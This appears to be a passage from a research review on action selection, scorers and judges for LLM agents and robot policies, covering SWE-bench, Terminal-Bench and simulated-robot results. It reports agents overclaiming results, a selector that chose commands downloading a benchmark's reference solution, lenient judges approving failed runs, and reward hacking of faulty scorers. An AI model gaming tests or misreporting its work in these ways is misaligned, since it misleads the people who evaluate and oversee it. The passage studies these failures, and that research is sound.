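In the two GPT-4o-mini results below the first row, step-level selection made the agent worse. GPT-4o-mini lost a third of its successes when it chose among its own actions without a checklist. When it chose among the actions of the stronger GPT-4o, it lowered that agent's performance even with a checklist. Random choice among the candidates would have left performance unchanged on average, so these scorers probably tended to give harmful actions higher scores.

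Web-Shepherd's gains show that a progress score can help without estimating value exactly. But Web-Shepherd sometimes made the typical myopic mistake of giving a low score to scrolling down a page when the next screen would have shown the information the agent needed. It also generated impossible subgoals, such as using a filter that the website didn't have, and would then have rewarded progress toward them.

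### Stronger agents and fewer selections

Most of these agents were weak and had plenty of room to improve. Zou and colleagues tested stronger ones on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They compared selecting at every step with selecting only when a small scorer rates the agent's proposed command low. In that case, the agent proposes more commands and the scorer picks one. Costs in the table are relative to the same agent without selection.

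| Selection | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Every step, scored by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Best of three runs, chosen by the agent's own model | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Only after a low rating | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

Selecting every command more than tripled the cost without measurable benefit. The agents had room to improve, since always picking the best of three runs would have given MiniMax-M2.7 a score of 82.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 80.6%. A strong agent's first proposal is usually sound, so most selections can improve little and may introduce an error.

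The selective method intervened at about 3.5% of steps, or fewer than two per run. Its scorer was a 4-billion-parameter model trained on ratings by GPT-5.6. Those ratings don't seem to be the main reason for the gain, because the same model without this training reached 76.9% with MiniMax-M2.7 by intervening at 12.6% of steps.

The improvements of 1.7 points are modest, and the reported variation is about one point. For MiniMax-M2.7, the researchers set the threshold for a low rating using 202 of the 500 test tasks, which may have inflated that result. They used one fixed threshold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found the same gain, so the effect probably isn't only due to tuning. The cost figures exclude the cost of running the small scorer.

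Selecting an action fails when every candidate is poor. Sun, Chen and colleagues (*Agent-Editing World Model*, 2026) instead trained a model to rewrite unproductive steps. The model labels each proposed step as critical, exploratory or noisy, and replaces the reasoning and command of a noisy step before anything runs. The exploratory label keeps the model from rewriting useful inspection steps, which a score for visible progress can undervalue.

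On six benchmarks covering web research, terminal work and software, rewriting beat both step-level and trajectory-level selection among three candidates, even though the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the selections. Its average lead over the best alternative was 6.7 points for an agent with 4 billion parameters, 5.2 for one with 9 billion and 3.2 for one with 35 billion. The rewriting model itself had 35 billion parameters and extensive training on agent tasks, so the smaller agents' gains came partly from the abilities of a more capable model.

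## Records of how action selection changes an agent's course

A success rate doesn't show whether a selector kept an agent from bad commands, made it work faster or led it into new mistakes. Bhandari and colleagues therefore studied the transcripts of their terminal experiments as well as the scores. K2-Horizon, with 375 billion parameters, and Qwen3.6, with 35 billion, proposed the commands. Each attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 four times without selection and four times in each selection setting. The settings had four or eight candidates per turn, with either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the selector. Both selectors solve more than 80% of these tasks on their own, more than either generator does. Some of the gains may therefore come from the selector's own knowledge, as they did when GPT-5.6 Sol chose commands for TMAX-9B.

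### How the attempts ended

The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in each way, averaged over the two selectors, and the average number of turns.

| Agent | Candidates | Solved | Wrong submission | Out of context | Out of time | Other error | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3 | 20.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 70 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 41 |
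| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7 | 20.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5 | 44.9 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 65 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 40 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2 | 34.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 34 |

Selection raised the success rate in every setting, but adding candidates helped only one combination of models. Qwen3.6's success rate rose from 53.1% with four candidates to 58.1% with eight when Kimi-K3 selected, but stayed at about 52% when DeepSeek selected. Bhandari and colleagues give no error bars for these rates. If all attempts were independent, each average gain would have a standard error of about three points, though the actual error is probably smaller because the same tasks were repeated. If the gains are real, the selectors met the average-advantage condition.

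Attempts took about 40 to 50% fewer turns, so with four candidates per turn, K2-Horizon wrote 2.7 times as much as it did alone instead of four times. Including the selector's output, the total was at least 3.6 times as much, enough for K2-Horizon alone to make three complete attempts and part of a fourth. Bhandari and colleagues didn't test choosing among complete attempts, so their results don't show whether that would be a better use of the computation than choosing among actions.

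The two agents improved in different ways. K2-Horizon submitted wrong answers about as often as before, but it almost stopped running out of context. Another 1.2 to 1.5 points of its improvement came from fewer errors in the last category, such as a sandbox that stopped responding or a test program that timed out. Those errors may have more to do with the infrastructure than with the commands. Qwen3.6 made far fewer wrong submissions. With eight candidates, they fell by 10.3 points, but successes rose by only 7.7 points and time-limit failures more than doubled. Every attempt had the same eight-hour limit, and each turn took longer because the agent had to wait for more candidates and for the selector.

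These are net changes, so they don't show what happened to individual attempts. Some attempts that no longer ran out of context may have ended in wrong submissions, while others that would have been wrong may have succeeded.

### A preference for visible work

To separate the selectors' preferences from the generator's tendencies, Bhandari and colleagues sorted commands into types by fixed rules and compared each choice with a random draw from the same candidates. Both selectors were more likely than chance to choose edits, tests and package installations, and less likely to choose commands that only read or inspected files. They also preferred longer commands that chained several operations together. The shorter attempts therefore don't mean that the agents did half as much work, because each turn contained more of it.

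Part of this preference comes from the selectors' instructions, which were to favour concrete, verifiable actions and to penalise repeating a failed action or submitting too early. A selector with other instructions might have favoured inspection more.

A preference for visible work can help an agent that investigates too long. In one task, K2-Horizon had to write a program that behaved exactly like a compiled one. None of its four unaided attempts wrote the required file, and one ran out of context after 170 turns. With selection, one of eight candidates at turn 47 drafted the program, while most of the others did more analysis. Kimi-K3 chose the draft, the agent corrected it by comparing its output with the original's, and the attempt succeeded at turn 84.

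The same preference led to failure on a task that Qwen3.6 had solved in all four unaided attempts. The agent had to merge user records and report conflicts under the names source_a, source_b and source_c. At turn 4, six of the eight candidates used those names, so a random choice would have had a 75% chance of using them. Kimi-K3 instead chose a script that used a, b and c, because it would run immediately and Kimi-K3 expected the only other script that would run immediately to crash. The chosen script crashed anyway. The agent repaired it, checked the report against its own wrong names and got a message that all checks had passed. Kimi-K3 then chose to submit, and the hidden test failed because the name source_a was missing.

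But the selectors didn't always favour visible progress. In another task, a repository test had failed, and all eight of Qwen3.6's candidates described the failure as unrelated to the work. Five rechecked things that already worked. DeepSeek chose one that only read the failing code, and the agent later repaired that code. Three of the four unaided attempts had submitted work that failed the repository's tests.

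Bhandari and colleagues also had a judge model check all 2,300 successful attempts for cheating. It flagged 0.9% of those without action selection and 0.7% of those with it, so cheating doesn't explain the gains. In one flagged attempt, though, the selector itself picked the commands that downloaded the benchmark's reference solution, which looks like progress if nothing in the instructions rules it out.

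### A judge's list of faults

Bhandari and colleagues had a language-model judge check transcripts for 28 faults, because command types can't show whether an agent tested the right thing or misread the task. They took 36 tasks that K2-Horizon had failed at least once without selection and drew one transcript per task from each setting, for a total of 360. The table gives the percentage of transcripts that the judge flagged for each of five faults.

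| Fault | K2-Horizon alone | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | Qwen3.6 alone | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping on a failed action | 24 | 10 | 8 | 42 | 26 | 24 |
| Retrying without diagnosis | 17 | 6 | 6 | 44 | 22 | 22 |
| Insufficient testing | 11 | 13 | 7 | 49 | 30 | 30 |
| Overclaiming results | 28 | 31 | 30 | 69 | 56 | 50 |
| Misunderstanding the goal | 0 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 10 | 12 |

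Looping fell by 14 to 18 points. Qwen3.6 also tested its work better, which fits its lower rate of wrong submissions. K2-Horizon got stuck less often but overclaimed about as much as before, which fits its unchanged rate of wrong submissions.

Its rise in misunderstood goals, about two of 72 transcripts, was the only statistically significant change for the worse. Chance alone would produce five or six significant results in 112 comparisons, so the rise at most justifies further checking.

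The improvements also call for some caution. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had also served as one of the selectors, so it might be biased toward choices like its own. Reporting the faults separately for the two selectors would help to check this, but Bhandari and colleagues don't do so. The rule-based labels, which don't depend on a judge, confirm that the selectors avoided repeated commands from Qwen3.6, but for K2-Horizon the difference from random choice wasn't significant.

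The choice of tasks also biases K2-Horizon's comparison in favour of selection. Suppose K2-Horizon solves a task 75% of the time. The task enters the sample only if at least one of four unaided attempts failed, and sets of four that meet this condition have an average success rate of 63%. A fresh set of attempts would average 75% even without a selector. Qwen3.6's results don't have this problem, because the tasks weren't chosen based on its failures.

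Bhandari and colleagues also compared failed attempts only, in case the judge was more lenient on attempts that ended well. The average number of faults fell from 3.9 to 2.7 for K2-Horizon and from 8.9 to 6.8 for Qwen3.6. This comparison removes that bias but adds another, because if selection turns attempts that would have got stuck into successes, the remaining failures will contain less looping even if selection changed nothing in them.

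The same models ran the same tasks with and without selection, so the experiment shows that selection changed how the agents worked. It doesn't show which change raised the success rate. Less looping could have helped more attempts succeed, or better early decisions could have both raised the success rate and reduced looping. Testing a selector that only blocked repeated commands and otherwise chose at random would help separate these explanations.

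### Errors that follow errors

If early mistakes make later steps go wrong, errors should cluster in transcripts. Rahman, Kim and colleagues looked for such clusters in 2,518 runs on software, terminal and science tasks in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and the software and terminal runs also had labels for every step. A step counted as a mistake if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from a solution.

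In software runs, 3.0% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those after a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread from one step to the next.

One mistake could plausibly lead an agent to make more, but differences between runs could also explain why wrong steps tend to follow wrong steps. Suppose a tenth of the runs involve tasks too hard for the agent, and 60% of the steps in those runs are wrong, compared with 2% in the others. Suppose also that no error causes another. Steps after a wrong step would still be wrong 47% of the time, compared with only 4.5% for steps after a correct step, because most wrong steps come from the hard runs. Separating this effect from real drift would require comparing continuations of the same run with and without the mistake.

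Whether an agent recovers from a mistake also depends on the task. Software agents solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained a mistake, while terminal agents did so in 19%. Rahman and colleagues think the reason is feedback, since a failing test can reveal an error that the agent's own reasoning missed. Under Ross and colleagues' bound, a mistake does much less harm when the agent can recover from it. However, the two groups differed in both tasks and models, and Rahman and colleagues call the comparison directional.

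In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct in itself, so a scorer that checked only that step would have approved it. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point. If a failure builds up from many weak choices, a scorer that catches one decisive blunder wouldn't help much.

### The wrong step and the step worth changing

One can test whether a step caused a failure by changing the step and rerunning the task from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that keeps the earlier steps, draws a new action from the same policy and lets the agent finish many times. The share of runs that fail shows how much the outcome depends on redoing the run from that point.

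But redrawing a step can prevent a failure that the step didn't cause. Suppose an agent first opens a README and later has an even chance of choosing a bad repair. Redrawing the first step would prevent the failure half the time, because the agent makes the later choice again too. Shah therefore assigns the cause to the last step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference. This rule found the right step in a simulated run with a known cause. If a failure needs two bad steps together, Shah uses a method that divides the responsibility between them.

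Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) produced the largest set of such reruns in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They took 1,864 runs by two agents in simulated apps, a household game and an online shop. After every step except the last, they inserted one of four kinds of help: a reflection by the agent's own model, a critic's feedback, an action written by a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. They then let the agent finish, which gave about 82,000 continuations.

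In failed runs that help could rescue, the most useful steps for intervention were in the middle, while a judge usually placed the first error in the last third. Help at a step judged wrong improved the result less than help at a step judged correct. The best step for one kind of help was also barely related to the best step for another, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.19 across the four kinds. Which step is critical therefore depends, like Q, on what one changes there and how the agent continues.

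Every kind of help lowered the scores of successful runs. In the simulated apps, the average loss from help at a random step reached 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures overstate the harm, because a successful run can't improve and some would have failed on a rerun without help. Still, they are a reason not to intervene at every step of a run that is going well.

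Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, changed the action itself, which is closer to what a selector does. They started from failed runs of an 8-billion-parameter research agent. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed five alternatives, and a Claude-based PRM scored them along with the agent's own action. If the agent's action scored low and an alternative scored high, they replaced the action with the alternative and let the small agent finish the run. They kept the replacement only if the new run succeeded.

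The PRM's scores alone gave 4,126 swaps, of which 671 passed this test. Most of the actions that the PRM scored as clearly better therefore failed to rescue the run when the agent continued from them. Testing every alternative without the PRM's screening gave 1,967 successful swaps, so the screening had also excluded about two thirds of the actions that worked. Some of those may have worked by luck, because each was tested with only one continuation and Li, Zeng and colleagues didn't report how often the agent succeeded when it simply tried again from the same step.

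They then trained the agent to prefer the better actions. On 103 research questions, its score rose from 35.9% to 43.6% with the untested swaps and to 49.5% with the tested ones. Using the PRM's scores to choose among five actions at each step, without any training, also raised success on the easiest questions from 46.2% to 56.2%. A scorer can therefore improve the average run even when it is wrong about many individual steps.

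### Scorers that approve what they read

A selector reads the same transcript at every turn, including the agent's earlier mistakes and its explanations for them. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) found that models that judge agents tend to accept what they see in the transcript, which it calls agreement bias. It tested 14 model configurations on about 1,300 runs from web and desktop tasks. The models recognised 80 to 96% of the successful runs, but they caught between 34% (Gemini 2.5 Lite) and 78% (GPT-5) of the failed ones. For example, judges approved a run in which an agent told to buy the cheapest item searched for the product and took the first result. A majority vote among several judgements barely helped, because most samples made the same mistake.

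The bias isn't universal. When Rahman and colleagues tested judges on software runs, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 32% of the failures, while GPT-5.5 caught 82% but raised many false alarms. Finding the first mistake was harder than noticing that a run had failed. The best of six frontier models identified it exactly in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed terminal runs.

These judges assessed runs rather than choosing among actions. Leniency needn't harm a selector that adds the same bonus to every candidate, because the ranking stays the same. It is riskier when candidates differ in how much they rely on an earlier mistake, or when one of them is to submit. In the record-merging task, the agent's own faulty check made submission look safe, and Kimi-K3 chose to submit. One transcript can't show that the check caused that choice, but giving the selector the same state without the check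 would test whether it did.

Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias by splitting the judgement into two steps. The model first describes what success would require, having seen only the task and the opening screen, and then judges the run against that description. This raised failure detection for all 14 configurations, by as much as 25 points. The first step also gives the model more time to reason, so the gain alone doesn't prove that the context caused the bias. But Andrade and colleagues report that writing the description and the judgement in a single step made results worse, because the models fitted their criteria to the run they were judging.

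The two-step judge also helped more than an ordinary judge while agents were working. In the web and desktop tasks, a judge checked the work whenever the agent tried to stop, and sent the agent back with comments if the task seemed unfinished. The ordinary judge raised success on the web tasks only from 45% to 46%, while the two-step judge raised it to 54%. In a simulated robot task, the judge could make the robot replan its next movements. Over 50 attempts, the ordinary judge reduced successes from 12 to 8, while the two-step judge increased them to 16.

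## Robot simulations with faulty scorers

An agent's transcript shows which action a selector chose, but not how a better scorer would have rated it. In a robot simulator, researchers can find this out by building a known fault into the scorer, letting it choose an action, then restoring the same state and scoring that action again without the fault. Any difference between the two scores comes from the fault. In mathematics or terminal work, researchers usually have no fault-free copy of the scorer to compare with.

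Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* with π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model controlled a simulated arm in 60 cases from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which a robot must handle objects without grasping them wrongly or touching obstacles or simulated human hands.

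At each decision, the policy proposed between 1 and 75 short action sequences, and the scorer predicted the first five control steps of each. The robot carried out those five control steps from the highest-scoring sequence, then the policy proposed a new set. An episode could include up to 40 such choices. The score was

½ × safety + ½ × progress.

Safety starts at 0 and falls by 0.2 for each predicted violation, to a minimum of −1. Progress ranges from −1 to 1 and rewards moving the gripper toward the object, grasping it, lifting it and carrying it toward its goal. The score leaves out everything after the fifth control step, so the selection is myopic even when the predictions are exact.

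Khattar and colleagues gave the scorer one of three faults: it added random errors, typically 10 cm, to the predicted positions of objects, simulated an arm that responded too weakly to commands, or simulated one that responded too strongly. The robot always moved in the correct simulator.

### From 1 candidate to 75

The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task without a violation, and the share with at least one violation.

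| Scorer | Candidates | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Average of the three faults | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, the faulty scorers produced about half of the perfect scorer's gain in safe completion, but only a fifth of its reduction in violations. None of them made the robot worse overall. The standard error of each safe-completion rate is about two points if the episodes are independent, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

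Position noise did the most damage. The actions chosen with it averaged a predicted score of 0.190, but scored only 0.020 without the fault. One reason is that an apparent 5 cm lift earns full credit for lifting, and random errors of this size give that credit to about three in ten predictions in which the object stays on the table.

Khattar and colleagues also report cases in which more candidates led to worse results. They chose these cases after seeing the results, to illustrate the effect.

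| Tasks and fault | Candidates | Safe completion | Violations | Episodes per rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 50 |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 50 |
| Handing over a soda can, noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 10 |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 10 |

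The human-safety result has the most support. With 18 repetitions per task instead of ten, safe completion still fell from 77% to 64%, while it stayed above 80% with the perfect scorer. The 18 repetitions seem to include the original ten, so this is only partly an independent check. The obstacle result was weaker with more repetitions.

Neither of these two groups clearly shows reward hacking, which Khattar and colleagues define as a rise in the predicted score that the true score or the robot's results don't match. In both groups, the predicted score also fell when the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. Reward hacking is clearer in a task with a frying pan and noisy positions, where going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true score of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task with the faulty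 scorer, but always did with a perfect one.

### Unsafe actions with safe predictions

A selector can choose an unsafe action even when the scorer predicts the violation. Grasping an object earns 0.4 for progress, so a grasp with one violation still scores 0.10 in total. A safe action that only moves the gripper 4 cm closer scores 0.05, so the selector chooses the grasp. It would make the same choice with a perfect scorer, because the weighting causes the problem.

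Khattar and colleagues studied violations that the scorer misses by applying a stricter rule to saved decisions with noisy position predictions. The rule discards every candidate with a predicted violation and picks the remaining one with the most predicted progress. It chose an unsafe action 95 times when choosing among 5 candidates and 161 times when choosing among 75.

The increase in unsafe choices between pools of 5 and 75 suggests that candidates with missed violations also tended to have higher predicted progress. If missed violations were equally common at every level of predicted progress, the chosen action would be unsafe equally often at both pool sizes. A shortcut through an obstacle, for example, may appear to make the most progress while the scorer predicts no contact. Like other overrated steps, such a shortcut is more likely to appear in a larger pool, and no filter based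 on the same predictions can remove it.

Part of the measured increase may come from a change in which decisions were counted. With 5 candidates, the rule found no apparently safe action at 268 decisions, and Khattar and colleagues left these out of the count. With 50 or more candidates, it always found one. Some of the 268 decisions may have been unusually dangerous, and they entered the count only with larger pools. But missed violations also rose under the other two faults, where this problem doesn't arise, from 17 to 50 with the arm too weak and from 16 to 42 with the arm too strong.

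### Softer selection and new weights

Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies with 75 candidates. The first draws a candidate at random, with probability proportional to

exp(β × score / σ),

where σ is the typical spread of scores within a pool. With β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and a very large β always picks the top score. With β = 8, a candidate that scores σ below the best is about 3,000 times less likely than the best, but one that scores 0.1σ below is almost half as likely. Moderate settings therefore mainly spread the choice among near-ties.

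With the arm too weak, β = 16 raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With the arm too strong, β = 8 raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. With noisy positions, the best setting reached 45.8% safe completion, compared with 44.5% for the top score. These figures are somewhat biased in the method's favour, because the best of four settings was chosen on the same cases.

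Two of these results are higher than the 49.8% the perfect scorer achieved with ordinary selection. The differences could be due to chance. If they are real, softer selection corrects for more than prediction errors, perhaps because the action with the best five-step score is often not the best for the whole task. Testing softer selection with the perfect scorer would help settle this, but Khattar and colleagues report no such test.

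The second remedy changes the weights of safety and progress to maximise the true score of the chosen actions on saved decisions. On the hardest human-safety tasks with the arm too strong, it raised safe completions from 34 to 43 of 50, compared with softer selection using the original weights. The wider results were mixed:

| Fault | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Arm too strong | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |
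| Arm too weak | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Noisy positions | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |

For noisy positions, the fitting procedure set the weight on safety to zero, which may explain the extra violations. The new weights also changed how strongly the scores affected selection. With the arm too weak, selection became three to four times less sensitive to the scores, so the loss may not come from the balance between safety and progress. The fitting also requires true scores for the candidates, which a robot outside a simulator doesn't have.

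### A wrong prediction or a short horizon

Myopic selection can fail because the scorer predicts the next few movements wrongly, or because it predicts them correctly but the important consequences come later. Khattar and colleagues test only the first cause. Their perfect scorer also predicts five control steps ahead, so comparing it with the faulty ones doesn't show how much the short horizon reduces performance. With the perfect scorer, the safe completion rate was about 50% with 5 candidates and no higher with 75. The remaining failures could come from the short horizon or from a policy that proposed no better candidates.

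Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, removed the prediction errors and varied the distance to the target instead. On 16 simulated manipulation tasks, a planner tried sequences of five control steps in the real simulator and chose the one that came closest to a target state. The robot succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead, but only 41% when it was twenty. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target to grasp an object properly, and a five-step distance score penalises this detour.

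The targets came from expert demonstrations, so a nearby target also revealed more of the expert's route. Another test avoided this problem by using an image of the finished task as the target. In that test, a learned model made the predictions, and looking thirty steps ahead instead of five raised the success rate from 30% to 47% with the same amount of computation.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, separate the two causes mathematically. Their planner samples 256 variations of a plan from a policy that copies demonstrations, scores the next 20 steps of each, and takes the first action of a weighted average of the plans. Searching harder puts more weight on the highest-scoring plans. They split the advantage of each action into

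true gain within the 20 steps + effect after the 20 steps.

The sum of these advantages over an episode equals the difference between the planner's result and the copied policy's, by the performance difference lemma. A bad scorer can make the first term negative, but the second can be negative even with a perfect scorer.

In the experiments, harder search lowered the return of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from 575 to 396 even with a perfect scorer, because the robot often toppled over after the planner's 20-step horizon. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980 with a perfect scorer but lowered it from 480 to 262 with a scorer trained on human preferences.

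In the most striking failure, hard search never opened a drawer in 20 runs, though the copied policy opened it in all ten of its runs. The search used a scorer trained on a person's comparisons of 300 pairs of clips. When the person expressed a preference, that preference matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary clips didn't show how well a scorer ranked the planner's own proposals. Another drawer scorer, trained on 500 simulated comparisons, was 88% accurate on held-out clips, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's proposals.

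Ordinary best-of-N had the same weakness. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, choosing among 16 noisy versions of the copied action lowered the drawer return from 755 to 530. With 2,000 comparisons, selection helped at every pool size tested. Labeling the planner's own attempts also helped. When they supplied half of the 500 comparisons, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. This is close to DAgger for scorers, since the new labels cover states that selection leads the robot into.

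### Scorers that helped robots

In *RoboMonkey* (2025), Kwok, Agia and colleagues trained a scorer to prefer whichever of two actions was closer to a human demonstrator's. On four real-robot tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, the scorer raised successes from 14 to 24 out of 40. On longer simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 49.8% to 56.5%. Each score covers a single movement, but it indirectly reflects some foresight because the demonstrator chose each movement with the whole task in mind.

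Using V-GPS, an older scorer that estimates value, produced only 12 successes on the same real-robot tasks, two fewer than the robot achieved without selection. Training a scorer on value therefore doesn't guarantee useful scores. The result doesn't show that value is a worse target, because the two scorers also differ in architecture and training data.

In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) scored higher-level actions, such as finding a tennis racket or picking it up. They trained the scorer on invented mistakes, including taking the wrong object or trying to grasp something before finding it. Choosing among 16 actions at each step raised success from 65% to 71% on one household benchmark and from 44% to 49% on another. Without this training, the same scoring model gave no improvement. The trained scorer also raised a 72-billion-parameter policy from 30% to 38%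 on the second benchmark, but the 3-billion-parameter policy trained for these tasks reached 44% without selection.

In *E-TTS*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) scored a robot's reasoning together with its action and considered earlier steps. Success on a real robot rose from 22% to 49% over 160 trials. A simpler version without the history or feedback lowered average success on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, from 85.6% to 81.8%. The loss came from one group of tasks, where success fell from 87.6% to 70.0%. The full method reached 90.8%.

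### Learned world models as scorers

Outside a simulator, a robot can't try an action and then restore the previous state, but it can use a learned world model to predict what would happen. *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* (2025) describes a simple version, in which the robot takes the proposed action sequence with the highest predicted reward. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) instead describes a method that favours the candidate that best fits the consensus among the predicted futures, and uses their disagreement to decide how long the robot should act before choosing again.

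Alrasheed and colleagues used a world model to choose among eight proposals from a VLA. Success across their 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On the seven tasks with room for improvement, scoring with the world model gave 82% of the gain from scoring with the real simulator, and using more than 16 candidates didn't help further. On tasks with new objects or motions, success stayed near zero because the VLA rarely proposed anything useful. Unlike the VLA, the world model also received nearby targets from expert demonstrations. An untrained model with the same targets did worse than no selection, so the targets alone don't explain the gain, but the method may still need them.

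Much harder search can exploit a world model's errors. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested a planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples new ones near them and repeats. On a navigation task, the plans' success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, although the predicted results kept improving. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. None of the scores they tried reliably separated failing plans from successful ones.

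Their remedy is to train a small network to infer the movement between predicted states. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match that movement. This raised the success rate after 30 rounds to 76%. The problem didn't appear everywhere. In six of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems solved earlier.

Simulators also allow a more direct test of value, by running every candidate to the end of the task. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 candidates at each of 48 saved decisions, using a model that predicts images along with its actions. A random choice succeeded 68.9% of the time, and choosing a successful candidate whenever there was one would have raised this to 79.2%. Choosing by the model's own value estimates succeeded only 66.7% of the time. Each candidate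 had only one continuation, so some of the apparent room for improvement may be luck that no scorer could predict.

At 42 of the 48 decisions, either all the candidates succeeded or all of them failed, so the choice made no difference. At the other six, 18% of the candidates succeeded. Choosing by the value estimates selected no successful candidates at these six, while random choice would have selected about one on average. In a second set of 64 decisions from all stages of the tasks, the choice mattered at 13. Across all 64, choosing by the value estimates succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 50.2% for random choice and 59.4% for the best possible choice.
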